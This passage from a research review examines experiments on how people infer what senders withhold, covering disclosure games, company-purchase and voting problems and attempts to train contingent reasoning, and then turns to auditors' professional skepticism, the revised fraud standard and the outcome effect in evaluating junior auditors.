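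No group received feedback while keeping one role. The two groups that changed roles differed only in feedback, so comparing them isolates its effect for people who play both roles. The appendix to the published 2021 article lists the same groups, so the final version has the same gap. The missing group would have been the closest match to the many people who check reports but never write one of the kind they check. Changing roles alone had no effect, which makes it less likely that feedback works only for people who have also been senders, but the experiment cannot rule this out.

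### Totals for all senders

People could also learn the sender's habits from statistics. After round 45, everyone in the groups with changing roles saw how many times the senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. These counts almost reveal the senders' selection rule. Across all the sessions without feedback, senders withheld 507 ones, 317 twos, 112 threes, 40 fours and 38 fives. Half of the withheld numbers were ones, and the average was 1.80.

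The receivers then played five more rounds. Among those who had never had feedback, the average guess after silence was 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw the totals and 2.17 in the five rounds after. The true average was about 1.6 in both periods. Among those who had received feedback all along, the average guess rose from 1.43 to 1.61, while the true average stayed near 1.3. Both changes moved the guesses further from the true average, but neither was statistically significant.

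This result seems to conflict with the urn experiment, in which knowing the exact rule removed the bias. But the urn subjects had the rule from the start and needed only one division to use it. Receivers in the number game got their table after 45 rounds, when their habits had settled. They also had to see that only the column of withheld numbers mattered and then take a weighted average of it. Nothing on the screen showed receivers that their own guesses had been too high. Round-by-round feedback supplied that information, and guesses responded to it. Because the two experiments used different tasks, the comparison only suggests that people need help turning a selection rule into a number.

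Higher stakes did not help either. Jin and colleagues asked 57 receivers to make one more guess after silence for ten times the usual payoff, against a computer that repeated a sender's earlier decision. Their average shortfall from the best guess was 9.3%, compared with 10.5% at normal stakes, a difference well within chance. Lack of effort therefore seems unlikely to explain the errors.

### Six correct answers that changed nothing

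Enke also tested feedback in the task where a computer mostly shows people numbers that agree with their first guess. Seventy-five people did six practice tasks. After every two, the computer reminded them of their estimates and showed them the true averages and the profit each estimate would have earned. They then did the same eight tasks as the main group, and the feedback did not detectably reduce their neglect.

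The number game gave people more practice, but less than its 45 rounds suggest. A person in the group with feedback was the receiver in only about half of the rounds, and senders stayed silent in a third of those. On average, she compared a guess after silence with the truth only 7.5 times. She had done so two or three times by the end of the first 15 rounds, and the average error over those rounds was already smaller than in the other groups. She also got other useful information, for example when she was the sender and saw how high the receiver had guessed. But the number of rounds probably explains only part of the difference in results.

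Whether the feedback reveals the cause of an error may matter more. In the number game, the screen showed that the sender had not reported the number and that the number was, say, 1, so the error and its cause appeared together. Enke's subjects learned the true average of six numbers but did not see the missing ones. They could not tell from this feedback whether an estimate that was 20 points too high came from bad luck, an arithmetic slip or a forgotten number.

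The errors also had no constant direction. In one of Enke's eight main tasks, a subject who followed her first number and guessed high saw 130, 130, 150 and 70. If she averaged these, she answered 120, which was 23 points above the truth of 96.7, because both missing numbers were 50. In another task, a subject who guessed low saw 50, 90, 50 and 130. If she averaged these, she answered 80, which was 13 points below the truth of 93.3. If the practice tasks mixed high and low first numbers in the same way, a subject who looked only at her errors could easily have taken them for noise. To see the pattern, she had to connect each error with her first guess and with what the computer had withheld because of it. A naive receiver in the number game could improve without making these connections, because her errors were mostly in the same direction and simply guessing lower would have helped.

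Enke did not test feedback that revealed the missing numbers, or a longer series of tasks, so this explanation is only a plausible one.

### Talking to another receiver

Two people might reason better than one, since either might think of the sender's motives. Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, tested this with 303 people at the University of Nottingham. Each round matched one sender with two receivers, who both tried to guess the same number. Roles and receiver pairs stayed fixed for 30 rounds, and nobody learned the truth after a round. In one treatment, the receivers could chat by computer for 60 seconds before each entered a guess.

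| Treatment | Average hidden number | Receivers' belief about it | Average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat, neutral wording | 1.962 | 2.186 | 2.263 |
| Chat | 1.960 | 2.139 | 2.232 |
| Restaurant wording | 1.817 | 2.108 | 2.189 |

For the belief column, the researchers asked every five rounds how often senders revealed each number, and paid for accurate answers. The chat had no statistically significant effect on beliefs or guesses, even among receivers who had actually chatted.

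Pairs chatted in 53% of the rounds in which the sender stayed silent, but few of their messages were about the sender. Of the 2,302 messages they sent, 611 were about what to guess, 85 were about what the sender had done, and only 70 gave a plausible reason for the sender's silence. Most of the rest were greetings and small talk. Pairs that exchanged more messages about the sender's behavior guessed lower, by about 0.05 for each message, but this may only mean that more skeptical people talk about the sender more.

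The useful argument came up in more than half of the pairs, but it usually amounted to saying that the number was probably low. Most receivers already seemed to know that, judging by their average guess, which was well below 3. They needed to know how low, and their partner was no better placed to say. Montero and Sheth note that talking does help people with some logic problems, in which a person can recognize the right answer as soon as someone explains it. In the number game, a receiver who heard a good argument could not check whether following it had improved her guess. Receivers who both chat and learn the truth might do better, but the experiment did not include that combination.

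The restaurant treatment tested whether a familiar setting would help. The sender became a restaurant owner, the receivers became customers, and the number became a food hygiene rating on a card like those British restaurants display. In a 2019 public survey, 62% of people said they associated a missing sticker with poor hygiene. The experiment's customers still guessed 2.189 after silence, about the same as receivers in the neutral version. Senders in the restaurant version predicted guesses of 1.89, compared with 2.29 in the neutral version, but disclosed about as often. They expected more skepticism than they met, as did the senders in Farina and Leccese's two-number game.

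These receivers at least adjusted in the right direction, and the survey answers were also in the right direction. But the receivers did not adjust enough, even with a familiar story or a partner.

### A change in the number of possibilities

A habit learned from feedback, such as guessing 1.5 after a blank, may fail when the set of possible numbers changes. In Li and Schipper's *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (2020), 372 people at the University of California, Davis, played 30 rounds as sellers and buyers, with roles randomly reassigned each round. The seller knew the quality of a good and had to send a message that included the true quality but could be vague, such as "2, 3 or 4". The buyer then chose how many units to buy, from one to four, and earned the most when that number matched the quality. A careful buyer assumes the lowest quality in the message, since a seller with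 a better good would have left that number out.

After each round, players saw only their own payoffs, but a buyer could work out the true quality from a table that showed the payoff for every combination of units and quality. For example, a buyer who took two units earned $8 if the quality was 1, $16 if it was 2, $12 if it was 3 and $11 if it was 4.

Half of the participants played with four quality levels throughout. The other half played 15 rounds with only levels 2 and 3, then 15 rounds with all four. Starting with the simpler game did not prepare people for the harder one, contrary to what Li and Schipper expected. They counted a round as unraveled when the true quality was the lowest in the seller's message and the buyer bought exactly that many units. Among people who started with two levels, 73.05% of rounds unraveled, and 68.89% did after they moved to four. The group that had four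 levels from the start reached 75.70%, but the comparison is imperfect because that figure covers all 30 rounds, including the group's early ones. Random choices would have produced 11.7% with four levels, so most participants were reasoning reasonably well. They reasoned somewhat better in later rounds, but Li and Schipper describe the evidence for learning as weak.

The two-level game may have taught buyers poorly because a wrong rule can earn as much in it as the right one. When a seller says "2 or 3", the buyer should take two units. She might conclude that she should buy the lowest quality mentioned, or that she should buy two units whenever a message is vague. Both rules earn her the same money for 15 rounds. When a seller then says "1, 2 or 3", she would buy one unit under the first rule and two under the second. Li and Schipper did not test this explanation.

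Some of the earliest laboratory work was more encouraging. Jin and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in which sellers chose whether to disclose an asset's quality and buyers then bid against each other. Both the prices and the quality of undisclosed items unraveled. In a 1999 experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, reports also converged on what the theory predicts. It is harder to tell from these results how individuals reasoned. Bidders in a first-price auction have a reason to bid less than they think an item is worth, so a low price for an undisclosed item can reflect ordinary bidding tactics as well as skepticism. In the 1999 experiment, receivers had to choose a price that senders could refuse, so they had more to learn than if they had only made a guess.

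### When the truth comes back

Jin and colleagues conclude that market forces may not be enough to bring out hidden information unless buyers get fast, precise feedback about their mistakes after each purchase. Shoppers soon find out whether a cereal is crunchy or a T-shirt keeps its color, but not how much fat was in a salad dressing or how clean a restaurant kitchen was. They buy houses and cars too rarely to learn much from each purchase.

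Fast feedback is not enough if it is about something other than the withheld item. Enke's subjects learned the true average within minutes, but the missing numbers were only part of that average. Readers of ordinary reports are usually worse off. An investor whose investment fails learns that her overall judgment was wrong, but she may never learn whether the cause was an omitted test result, a bad market or bad luck.

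Readers also need to learn the truth whatever they decide. Receivers in the number game saw the hidden number whether they had guessed 1 or 5. But an investor who turns down a company because its report has a gap often never learns what was left out. She can learn much less from the gaps she was wrong to suspect than from the ones she trusted, so experience could make her steadily more wary without making her better at telling harmful omissions from harmless ones. To teach reviewers the difference, an organization can plant harmful omissions in some of the reports they check and leave harmless gaps in others, then show them what was missing in each while they still remember their judgments.

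## Training people to reason through hidden cases

A reviewer who never finds out what past reports left out can't learn from feedback. She has to work out what a gap means by contingent reasoning, going case by case through what the sender might be hiding. Economists have mostly studied this skill outside disclosure, in experiments on buying companies, voting and trading. When they changed a problem to require less of this reasoning, many more people got it right. Teaching people the reasoning usually helped less, and some of what they learned stopped working as soon as the problem changed.

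### The company-purchase problem

Samuelson and Bazerman introduced the standard problem in 1985. *Bounded awareness* reproduces a version by Bazerman and Moore in which one company wants to buy another whose value depends on an oil exploration project. A share is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the present owners, and it would be worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the true value when they receive the offer, and they sell if the offer is at least that much.

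An offer of $60 loses the buyer $9 on average. The owners accept it only if a share is worth $60 or less to them, which happens 60% of the time. Those shares are worth $30 on average to the owners and $45 to the buyer, so she loses $15 on an average purchase. The offer seems to leave her a $15 profit if she overlooks the owners' decision, because the average share is worth $50 to them and $75 to her.

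She also loses money on average with any other offer. If she offers b, the shares she gets are worth an average of b/2 to their owners and 0.75b to her, a loss of a quarter of what she pays. She should offer nothing, even though any share would be worth more to her than to its owner.

Interpreting silence requires the same step. The receiver who guesses 3 after a blank in the number game and the buyer who values a share at $75 both calculate an average correctly, but over the wrong set of cases. The receiver includes numbers that the sender would have shown, and the buyer includes shares worth more than $60, which the owners would have kept.

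### Two ways to get it wrong

A buyer who offers too much may have misjudged the seller, overlooked what acceptance implies, made an arithmetic error or enjoyed the gamble. According to *Cognitive Limitations*, a survey of this research by Niederle and Vespa (2023), Charness and Levin (2009) were the first to replace the seller with a computer that sold whenever the price covered the value. Buyers knew this rule, so misjudging the seller could not explain their mistakes.

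Charness and Levin also ran a version with only two values. Say a firm is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, and is again worth 50% more to the buyer. If the buyer offers 120, she always gets the firm. She gains 60 if it is the good one (180 − 120) and loses 90 if it is the bad one (30 − 120), so she loses 15 on average. If she offers 20, she gains 10 when the firm is bad and gets nothing when it is good, so she gains 5 on average. She should offer 20 unless she is very fond of risk. Esponda and Vespa (2012) report in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* that about half of the subjects still chose the high price.

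Esponda and Vespa point out that forgetting what acceptance implies cannot be the mistake in the $60 offer. A buyer who forgot this would think that 20 might buy her an average firm, worth 1.5 × 70 = 105 to her, so she would choose the low price too. When a later experiment asked buyers who offered 120 to write advice for others, they tended to mention the possible gain of 60 and leave out the possible loss of 90, so they seem to have thought through only the good case.

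A reader may forget that leaving something out of a report is a choice, or she may think of one harmless explanation for the omission and stop there. A lesson about senders' motives would help with the first mistake, but to avoid the second she needs a habit of going through the remaining cases.

### Making every case certain

In *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) tested whether people stop at one case because it is hard to handle two values at once or because it is hard to think about values that may not turn out to be real. They gave 188 online workers the usual problem, with one firm of unknown value. Another 183 faced two firms, one of each value, and made a single offer that went to both. In this version, an offer of 120 would lose 90 on one firm and gain 60 on the other, for a certain loss of 30. The researchers doubled the payoffs in the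 usual problem so that every offer had the same average profit in both versions.

Each person played 20 rounds in which the low offer was best, then five in which the high offer was best because the two values were close together. When the values were 50 and 54, for example, even the worse firm was worth 75 to the buyer. The researchers counted people as right only if they made the low offer in the last five of the 20 rounds and the high offer in all of the five later rounds. With one uncertain firm, 19.7% of people did this, compared with 41.5% when both firms were certain.

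The five extra rounds were meant to identify buyers who were only following a rule of thumb. Among people facing one uncertain firm, 8% made the low offer in both sets of rounds. That offer was right only in the first set, so these buyers were not telling the two situations apart, much like a reader who is suspicious of every omission.

The size of the improvement depends on this strict standard. The *Online Appendices for "Failures in Contingent Reasoning"* also count individual offers instead of people, and report that 43% of offers were at exactly the lower value with uncertainty and 54% without it.

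Other people bought a single firm whose value they knew, so they only had to offer that value. In the last ten rounds, 62.6% did so every time. More than a third therefore failed at least once even when nothing was hidden, and training in contingent reasoning would not have fixed that. The 62.6% is 42.9 points higher than the 19.7% for people who faced both uncertainty and two possible values. Uncertainty accounted for 21.8 points of that gap, and having to consider two values at once accounted for the rest.

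The written advice helps to explain the effect of certainty. Two possible offers and two possible values make four outcomes, and 52.5% of people with two certain firms mentioned all four in their advice, compared with 26.6% of people with one uncertain firm. Niederle and Vespa suggest that a buyer with one firm can work out a possible payoff, such as a gain of 60, without considering the other value, while a buyer with two certain firms must add up the results from both to get any payoff.

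Real purchases do not come in pairs with known values, so this design is more useful for locating the difficulty than for fixing it. A reader could borrow the idea by asking what a hundred senders who left this item blank were hiding, instead of what this one is hiding. But when Jin and colleagues showed receivers the actual counts of the numbers senders had withheld, the receivers' guesses did not improve.

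### Seeing the other side's move first

Esponda and Vespa ran a voting experiment at New York University. A jar holds ten balls, and the subject knows how many are red and how many are blue. A computer draws one ball, and the subject votes on its color along with two other computers that have seen it. She earns $2 if the majority vote matches the ball's color. Her screen shows the rule that the two voting computers follow. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a stated probability and red otherwise.

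The subject should always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. Her vote decides the result only when the two computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. After 45 rounds without feedback, 22% of subjects voted this way. Most of the others voted for the more common color in the jar, or for the color the computers were more likely to choose.

A different group saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and 78% of them voted blue when the computers disagreed. So most people could work out what a split vote meant when they saw one, but when the votes were hidden, few considered what a split would mean.

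People improved even without seeing the votes. Niederle and Vespa describe a later version in which the jar held seven red balls and three blue, one computer always voted red, and the other always voted for the true color. About 15% of participants voted correctly. The experimenters told other participants that their vote would count only if the computers disagreed, which was already true under majority rule, and 54% voted correctly. The other 46% voted incorrectly even with the relevant case spelled out, so they had some other difficulty.

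Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2019), in *Learning from unrealized versus realized prices*, found a similar effect in trading. Participants bought or sold one unit of an asset worth either a high or a low amount. The price was higher if an earlier trader with private information had bought, so a high price made the asset more expensive but also suggested it was worth more. Some participants set a limit before they knew the price, buying below it and selling above it, while others saw the price before deciding. When ignoring the information in the price led to the wrong trade, participants who set limits made that trade 37% of the time, compared with 19% for those who saw the price.

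In another version, participants said what they would do at one possible price that had not yet occurred. Their results fell about midway between those of the other two groups, so the difficulty seems to come partly from the number of prices to consider and partly from their being hypothetical. The gap between the two main groups remained when an automatic mechanism replaced the earlier trader, so the difficulty did not come from interpreting another person's behavior.

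### How far the comparison with silence goes

In the number game, the receiver sees the sender's move before she guesses, which is the change that helped most in the voting experiment. Receivers still guess too high. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker note that inferring something from a hypothetical event is different from inferring something from an absence, as receivers must when a sender stays silent.

The voting problem with visible votes is a closer match. A person who sees one red vote and one blue vote has to reason that if the ball were red, both votes would be red. Similarly, a receiver who sees a blank has to reason that if the number were 5, the sender would have shown it. Most people made the first inference, but they could read the computers' rule, which left only one possible color. The receiver has to guess the sender's rule and then average the numbers it leaves. As in the urn experiment,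 knowing the rule may help a reader more than a lesson in logic would.

Hypothetical cases matter more to people who decide before they see the report. An investor who decides in advance how much to mark a company down for a missing audit is like a trader setting a limit. None of these experiments tested her situation, but if the trading result carries over, she will underestimate how much she can infer from a missing audit, and she should reconsider the markdown when a company actually leaves the audit out.

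### Teaching the reasoning

An easier version of a problem helps only the people who get that version, and readers of reports usually have to take what the sender gives them. Whether people can learn to do the reasoning unaided is therefore a separate question. Both the voting and the company-purchase experiments included attempts to teach it, with these results:

| What people got | Correct without it | Correct with it |
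|---|---|---|
| Voting: 93 earlier rounds in which the computers' votes were visible | 22% | 21% |
| Voting: two leading questions | 22% | 28% |
| Voting: a written explanation, after the questions | 28% | 57% |
| Voting: feedback after each of 45 rounds | 22% | 50% |
| Company purchase: 25 earlier rounds with a firm of known value | 19.7% | 27.8% |

The people in the first row had just shown that they could draw the right conclusion from a split vote. They had faced about 41 such cases while making recommendations for a partner. When Esponda and Vespa hid the votes again, these people did no better than those who had never seen the votes. Solving the easy version apparently did not lead them to imagine the split vote for themselves.

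The questions covered the parts of the argument. One was whether the subject's vote could change the result if the ball was red. Of the 76 people still voting wrongly in the groups with and without feedback, 62 correctly answered that it could not, but only five of the 76 then started voting correctly. Niederle and Vespa conclude from evidence like this that people understand the pieces of the problem but have trouble putting them together. Students could therefore get perfect scores on a quiz about each step and still be unable to solve the problem.

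The written explanation helped more. Of the 71 people across both groups who were still voting wrongly when they read it, 24 voted correctly in all four rounds that followed. The first of these rounds repeated the example in the explanation, and about three quarters of all subjects got it right. Many of them then failed when the experimenters swapped the roles of red and blue, probably because they had learned to vote blue without learning why. Esponda and Vespa add that the explanation came late in a long session and that nobody earned money for reading it carefully, so a proper lesson might do better.

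Feedback raised the share of correct voters about as much as the explanation did. It has worked less well in the company-purchase problem. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues report that in Charness and Levin's experiments, feedback made people less likely to offer prices that could never be best, such as 70 when the firm is worth 20 or 120, but feedback and experience did not stop them from offering too much. A buyer who offers 120 gains 60 half of the time, so her offer often seems right. With two certain firms, she would see a loss of 30 every time. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues expected feedback to teach people faster in that version, so they gave none in either version.

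People learned to connect the price of a firm with its value through 25 practice rounds, without feedback, in which the firm's value was known. The practice raised the share who were right about one uncertain firm by eight percentage points, much less than the 21.8 points gained by making both firms certain.

The lessons and tests all took place in a single session, which lasted about 40 minutes for the online workers and up to about two hours for the voters. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the gains would last a week or carry over from colored balls to a company's accounts. The voting results give reason to doubt that they would carry over, since swapping two colors undid part of the lesson.

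The swapped colors suggest varying the examples from the start of a course on reading selected reports. If every exercise has a sender hiding bad news, students can pass by learning to assume the worst. They also need exercises in which the sender has no evidence, and others in which the sender gains from a low estimate and so hides the high numbers. Assuming the worst will then fail during the course, when a teacher can explain why.

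### Giving people the list of cases

Having people write the cases down may also help, an approach somewhere between teaching the reasoning and redesigning the problem. Niederle and Vespa describe a study by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) in which employees at a large American firm often chose health insurance plans that cost more than another available plan, whatever their health turned out to be. The researchers reproduced the mistake online, where 48% of participants chose such a plan. The share fell to 18% among other participants who got help working out what each plan would cost them if they were unhealthy, moderately healthy or very healthy.

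A reader could do the same with a blank in the number game. She writes down the numbers from 1 to 5, marks the ones the sender would have shown, and averages the rest. If she thinks senders show 3, 4 and 5, she averages 1 and 2 and guesses 1.5. If some senders have no evidence, she also has to allow for blanks that hide nothing. The insurance result suggests that such a list would help, but the reader has to judge what the sender would have done, whereas a plan's cost in each state of health can be calculated.

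A receiver could make that judgment by asking herself what she would have done as the sender. Niederle and Vespa describe a study of guessing games by Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle, in which people nearly always chose well against a strategy the experimenters described to them. They chose well against their own past moves much less often, unless the experimenters first had them reproduce those moves. This may explain why changing roles did not help receivers in the number game, since nothing reminded them of their own choices as senders when they saw a blank. A receiver who first had to answer "would you have shown a 2?" might guess lower.

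The evidence on asking people to predict the other side's move is mixed. In several experiments people played differently after making the prediction, and in others it made no difference. Farina and Leccese had hoped that a disclosed number next to a blank would serve as this kind of aid, but it did not make receivers more skeptical.

### When the reader prefers not to know

Training in reasoning assumes that people want the right answer. An investor who already owns the shares, or a manager who has promised results, may be able to see what a gap in a report implies but prefer to ignore it. If motive is the obstacle, better reasoning skills will not remove it.

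The company-purchase experiment tested a simple version of this objection, that buyers overpay because they like the gamble. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues offered people a direct choice between gambles with the same payoffs as a low and a high offer. In one pair, the choice was between an even chance of 0 or 20 points and an even chance of losing 180 or winning 120. Of the people who had faced one uncertain firm, 68.6% never chose the riskier gamble in the three pairs they saw. Allowing for these choices hardly changed the difference between the two versions of the problem. So most people who overpaid probably didn't want the gamble they took.

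Lack of effort is not a good explanation either. A subject's vote in the voting experiment seldom mattered, which might have made thinking hard seem pointless. But people who could see the computers' votes still voted correctly when their own votes mattered, even though they knew from experience that this was rare. The typical subject had cast a deciding vote in only 7 of the first 45 rounds.

These experiments show that people reason badly about hidden cases even when they have no reason to prefer a wrong answer. Participants had no stake in whether a ball was red or blue, so the experiments did not test how people reason when they want a particular answer. To find out how much motive matters, an experimenter could give the same selective report to people who would welcome its conclusion and to people with no stake in it, and train half of each group. If training helped only the people with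 no stake, an organization would do better to replace reviewers who have a stake in a report than to train them.

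## Raising professional skepticism among auditors

Investors rely on outside auditors, who are supposed to have no stake in the results, to check the financial statements that a company's managers prepare. The managers know more than the auditors do and usually want the figures to look good. Accounting researchers and regulators have long worried that auditors do not doubt these statements enough.

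Unlike the receiver in the number game, an auditor can respond to a gap by asking for documents, questioning staff or testing more transactions. This takes hours, and most suspicions turn out to have an innocent explanation. She has to choose which to pursue, and her superiors then judge how she spent the time. Firms have tried prompts and training, but the clearest experimental results concern how superiors reward and punish skepticism.

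### What auditing standards require

International standards define professional skepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs that the accounts may contain a misstatement (a wrong or missing item, whether through error or fraud) and a critical assessment of the evidence. There are two views of how suspicious an auditor should be. Under the neutral view, she assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty until she has seen the evidence. Under presumptive doubt, she assumes some dishonesty by managers until the evidence shows otherwise.

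The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors use in more than 130 jurisdictions. In July 2025 it published a revised version of ISA 240, its standard on fraud, as *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). The revision applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so calendar-year companies will first be audited under it for 2027. The British version, which the Financial Reporting Council lists as *ISA (UK) 240*, takes effect on the same date. In the United States, the American Institute of CPAs proposed updating its own standard days before the international revision was published, as Cohn reported in *IAASB revises auditor fraud standard*.

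The revised standard combines the two views. Auditors must take the neutral position when designing their tests, favoring neither evidence that supports the managers' claims nor evidence that contradicts them. For revenue, however, they start by presuming a risk of fraud, and they should set that presumption aside only in limited circumstances, according to the IAASB's fact sheet on the standard. If fraud is more common in revenue than in other accounts, this combination comes close to calibrated skepticism, because auditors apply extra doubt where misstatements are more likely.

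*Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), by the board's staff, explains some deletions in the revision. The old text told auditors to stay skeptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of the managers' honesty. The board removed the mention of past experience because critics feared it might weaken skepticism and the board wants auditors to approach each audit afresh. Conlon's results on reminders make the fear plausible. The board also deleted a sentence that let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. That change may matter less, because the general principle is still in another standard.

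Auditors must investigate if people in the company give inconsistent answers or if a document may not be authentic. Both duties begin with something the auditor has noticed, and an omission may produce no such sign. Other requirements are more useful for finding omissions. For example, before finishing, auditors must consider whether they have enough suitable evidence about the fraud risks they identified. They must also compare managers' earlier estimates with what happened later. This works like outcome feedback about the sender. If managers have underestimated bad debts three years in a row, the auditor knows that their estimates tend to be too low.

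A separate revised standard, on whether a company can stay in business, requires auditors to consider whether managers' judgments may together indicate bias even if each one is reasonable. Suppose managers make eight independent judgments, each of which could reasonably lean toward optimism or pessimism. If they had no preference, the chance of all eight leaning toward optimism would be only 1 in 256. An auditor who approved the judgments one at a time would miss this pattern.

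### More doubt or better detection

These rules aim to make auditors more skeptical, but researchers disagree on how to measure skepticism. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, note that studies commonly use an auditor's rating of the risk of misstatement and the amount of evidence she demands. Both measures go up if she doubts everything more.

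Suppose 5 of a company's 100 accounts contain a misstatement, and an instruction to be skeptical leads an auditor to choose 40 accounts for extra testing instead of 20. She now looks more skeptical. But if she chooses at random, she will pick two of the misstated accounts on average instead of one, and the testing will take twice as many hours. The firm could have got the same result by raising her quota. The instruction has improved her judgment only if misstated accounts make up a larger share of those she chooses.

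### Prompts, lessons and lists

According to Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, some international firms tried to make their auditors more skeptical in general after the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, raised concerns. The firms had staff fill in a questionnaire, the Hurtt Professional Skepticism Scale, and told them their scores. They also prompted those who scored low to be more skeptical.

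The score measures a person's general disposition, so an auditor can't use it or the prompt to work out which accounts deserve more doubt. In the urn experiment, a warning that left out the selection rule hardly changed people's guesses. Auditors might respond more strongly because the request comes from their employer. If they do, the firm needs to check whether they are finding more misstatements or only working longer.

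A prompt can also direct attention to the sender's motives. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a 2008 doctoral dissertation, tested a prompt that asked auditors to link the warning signs at a client to its managers' goals. Auditors given this prompt identified more of the relevant fraud risks. The number of relevant risks identified is a better measure of detection than a rating of suspicion would be, though a full test would also count the harmless matters that auditors flagged. The dissertation treats identifying a risk and choosing a test that would expose the fraud as separate questions.

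Training can also teach auditors what to do with a warning sign. Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015), in *Training Auditors to Perform Analytical Procedures Using Metacognitive Skills*, trained lower-level auditors, who do worse than managers and partners at comparing a company's figures with expected values. The auditors first generated possible explanations for unusual evidence, then evaluated those explanations to narrow them down.

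A case that other researchers used shows why the order matters. A division's sales rise by 7% while its workforce and production space each shrink by about 20%. An auditor who thinks of outsourcing might stop there, because it would explain all three changes. If she first lists the alternatives, she might add higher prices, a mistake in the staff figures, and sales recorded too early. She can then work out what evidence each would have left. Outsourcing should have left a contract and payments to a supplier, while early recording should show up as deliveries dated after the sale.

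This exercise is contingent reasoning with the cases written down, and it suits the buyers in the company-purchase experiments who seemed to consider only the good case. According to Strategic Finance's *Improving Critical Thinking Skills*, the study was about how to help auditors reach the correct explanation, whereas a general call for doubt may only make them more suspicious, which does not bring them closer to it. Researchers have generally found such training effective for structured tasks that auditors can anticipate. Omissions are harder to prepare for, because the unusual evidence that starts the exercise may itself be missing.

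Checklists are a cheaper aid. The appendices to the revised fraud standard give examples of fraud risk factors, procedures that auditors might use and circumstances that may indicate fraud. An auditor who uses them is less likely to forget a familiar warning sign, but she may treat the list as complete. Like Conlon's reminders, a long list may draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. Managers can read the standard too, and a dishonest one can avoid the listed signs, so auditors must include some unpredictable procedures in their work. To find out whether a checklist improves detection, a researcher would have to test it on frauds whose signs it omits, and on companies that show some listed signs but have committed no fraud.

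### The outcome effect

Auditors also learn from what happens when they act on their skepticism, and much of that experience discourages them. Material misstatements are rare. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, cite a study of 160 samples from 51 audits in which nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement. Of the auditors in their own experiment, 26% had never detected a material misstatement.

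An auditor who investigates a warning sign usually learns that it was harmless. If she doesn't investigate, she may never find out whether that was a mistake. Experience could therefore make her too trusting, just as it could make an investor too wary if he turns down companies with gaps in their reports.

Superiors add to the problem. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found that superiors judge a junior auditor's doubt by whether it uncovered a misstatement, even when her judgment and actions were the same either way, which is known as the outcome effect. They argue that the right criterion is "not what they found, but what the evidence suggested they might find".

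The original experiment tested 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, from one international firm. Brazel, Gimbar, Maksymov and colleagues (2019), in a paper also called *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated it with 89 seniors from two of the eight largest international firms. Each senior evaluated Sam, a fictional junior auditor who had noticed that sales and staff numbers were moving in opposite directions. Sam collected more evidence, went over budget, and found that the division had moved some operations overseas. In one version everything was in order, and in the other the overseas operation had recorded revenue too early.

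The seniors rated Sam's overall performance from −5 (below expectations) through 0 (met expectations) to +5 (above expectations). The average was 3.26 when Sam found a misstatement and 1.65 when he did not. The gap is almost one standard deviation of the ratings within each group, and nearly the same as in the original study, where the averages were 3.18 and 1.69. These seniors had more experience of auditing and of evaluating staff than those in the original study, so practice does not seem to remove the effect.

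Sam was rated above "met expectations" even when he found nothing. His penalty was a smaller bonus for the same work. Neither experiment included a version in which Sam saw the inconsistency and ignored it, so the results do not show that seniors prefer auditors who ignore inconsistencies. The difference in ratings can still matter a great deal, because firms rank auditors against their peers, and small differences can lead to large ones in pay and promotion.

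The evidence would be stronger if it came from more research teams. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only the 2019 paper on its page for *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, and Brazel and Schaefer worked on both papers.

### Attempts to remove it

The first remedy was consultation, because a supervisor who hears about the problem in advance and can give guidance should remember why the extra work seemed necessary. In the 2016 experiment, the effect persisted after both moderate and extensive consultation. It also persisted when the seniors were told that the client's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) strongly supported the team, which should have protected Sam from an annoyed client and an overspent budget.

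In the replication, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues gave about half of the seniors a written explanation in the budget file. It described the inconsistency, cited the auditing standards that called for a response, and listed the additional procedures, including doubling the number of items tested. The other seniors saw only that Sam had gone over budget.

| | Average rating, no misstatement | Average rating, misstatement | Gap |
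|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation in the budget file | 1.63 | 3.17 | 1.54 |
| Explanation in the budget file | 1.67 | 3.35 | 1.68 |

The explanation made no significant difference to the ratings. When Sam found nothing, seniors who had read the explanation were somewhat more likely to call the extra hours a normal cost of the audit rather than lost time, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the 89 seniors, 17 misremembered whether they had seen a detailed explanation, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

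The seniors who read the explanation knew why Sam had investigated and still marked him down, so forgetting cannot be the whole problem. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues suggest showing supervisors several fruitless investigations at once, to make clear how common they are, or holding supervisors more accountable for their evaluations. A firm could also have supervisors rate the decision to investigate before anyone knows the result, so that the outcome cannot influence that rating. This needs its own test, since supervisors might still penalize a fruitless investigation elsewhere in the evaluation.

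### When a reward makes auditors less skeptical

The obvious alternative is to reward auditors for justified skepticism even when it uncovers no misstatement. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer call such skepticism "costly" because it uses up time and goodwill. They gave 112 practicing auditors a case in which the auditors had already done such work for an unfamiliar supervisor. In the case, half had received a positive evaluation for it and half a middling one.

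Each auditor then reviewed a client's sales. The financial data supported the reported growth, but other measures, such as the number of customers, had fallen by a small, moderate or large amount. The researchers recorded whether the auditor decided the account needed more investigation.

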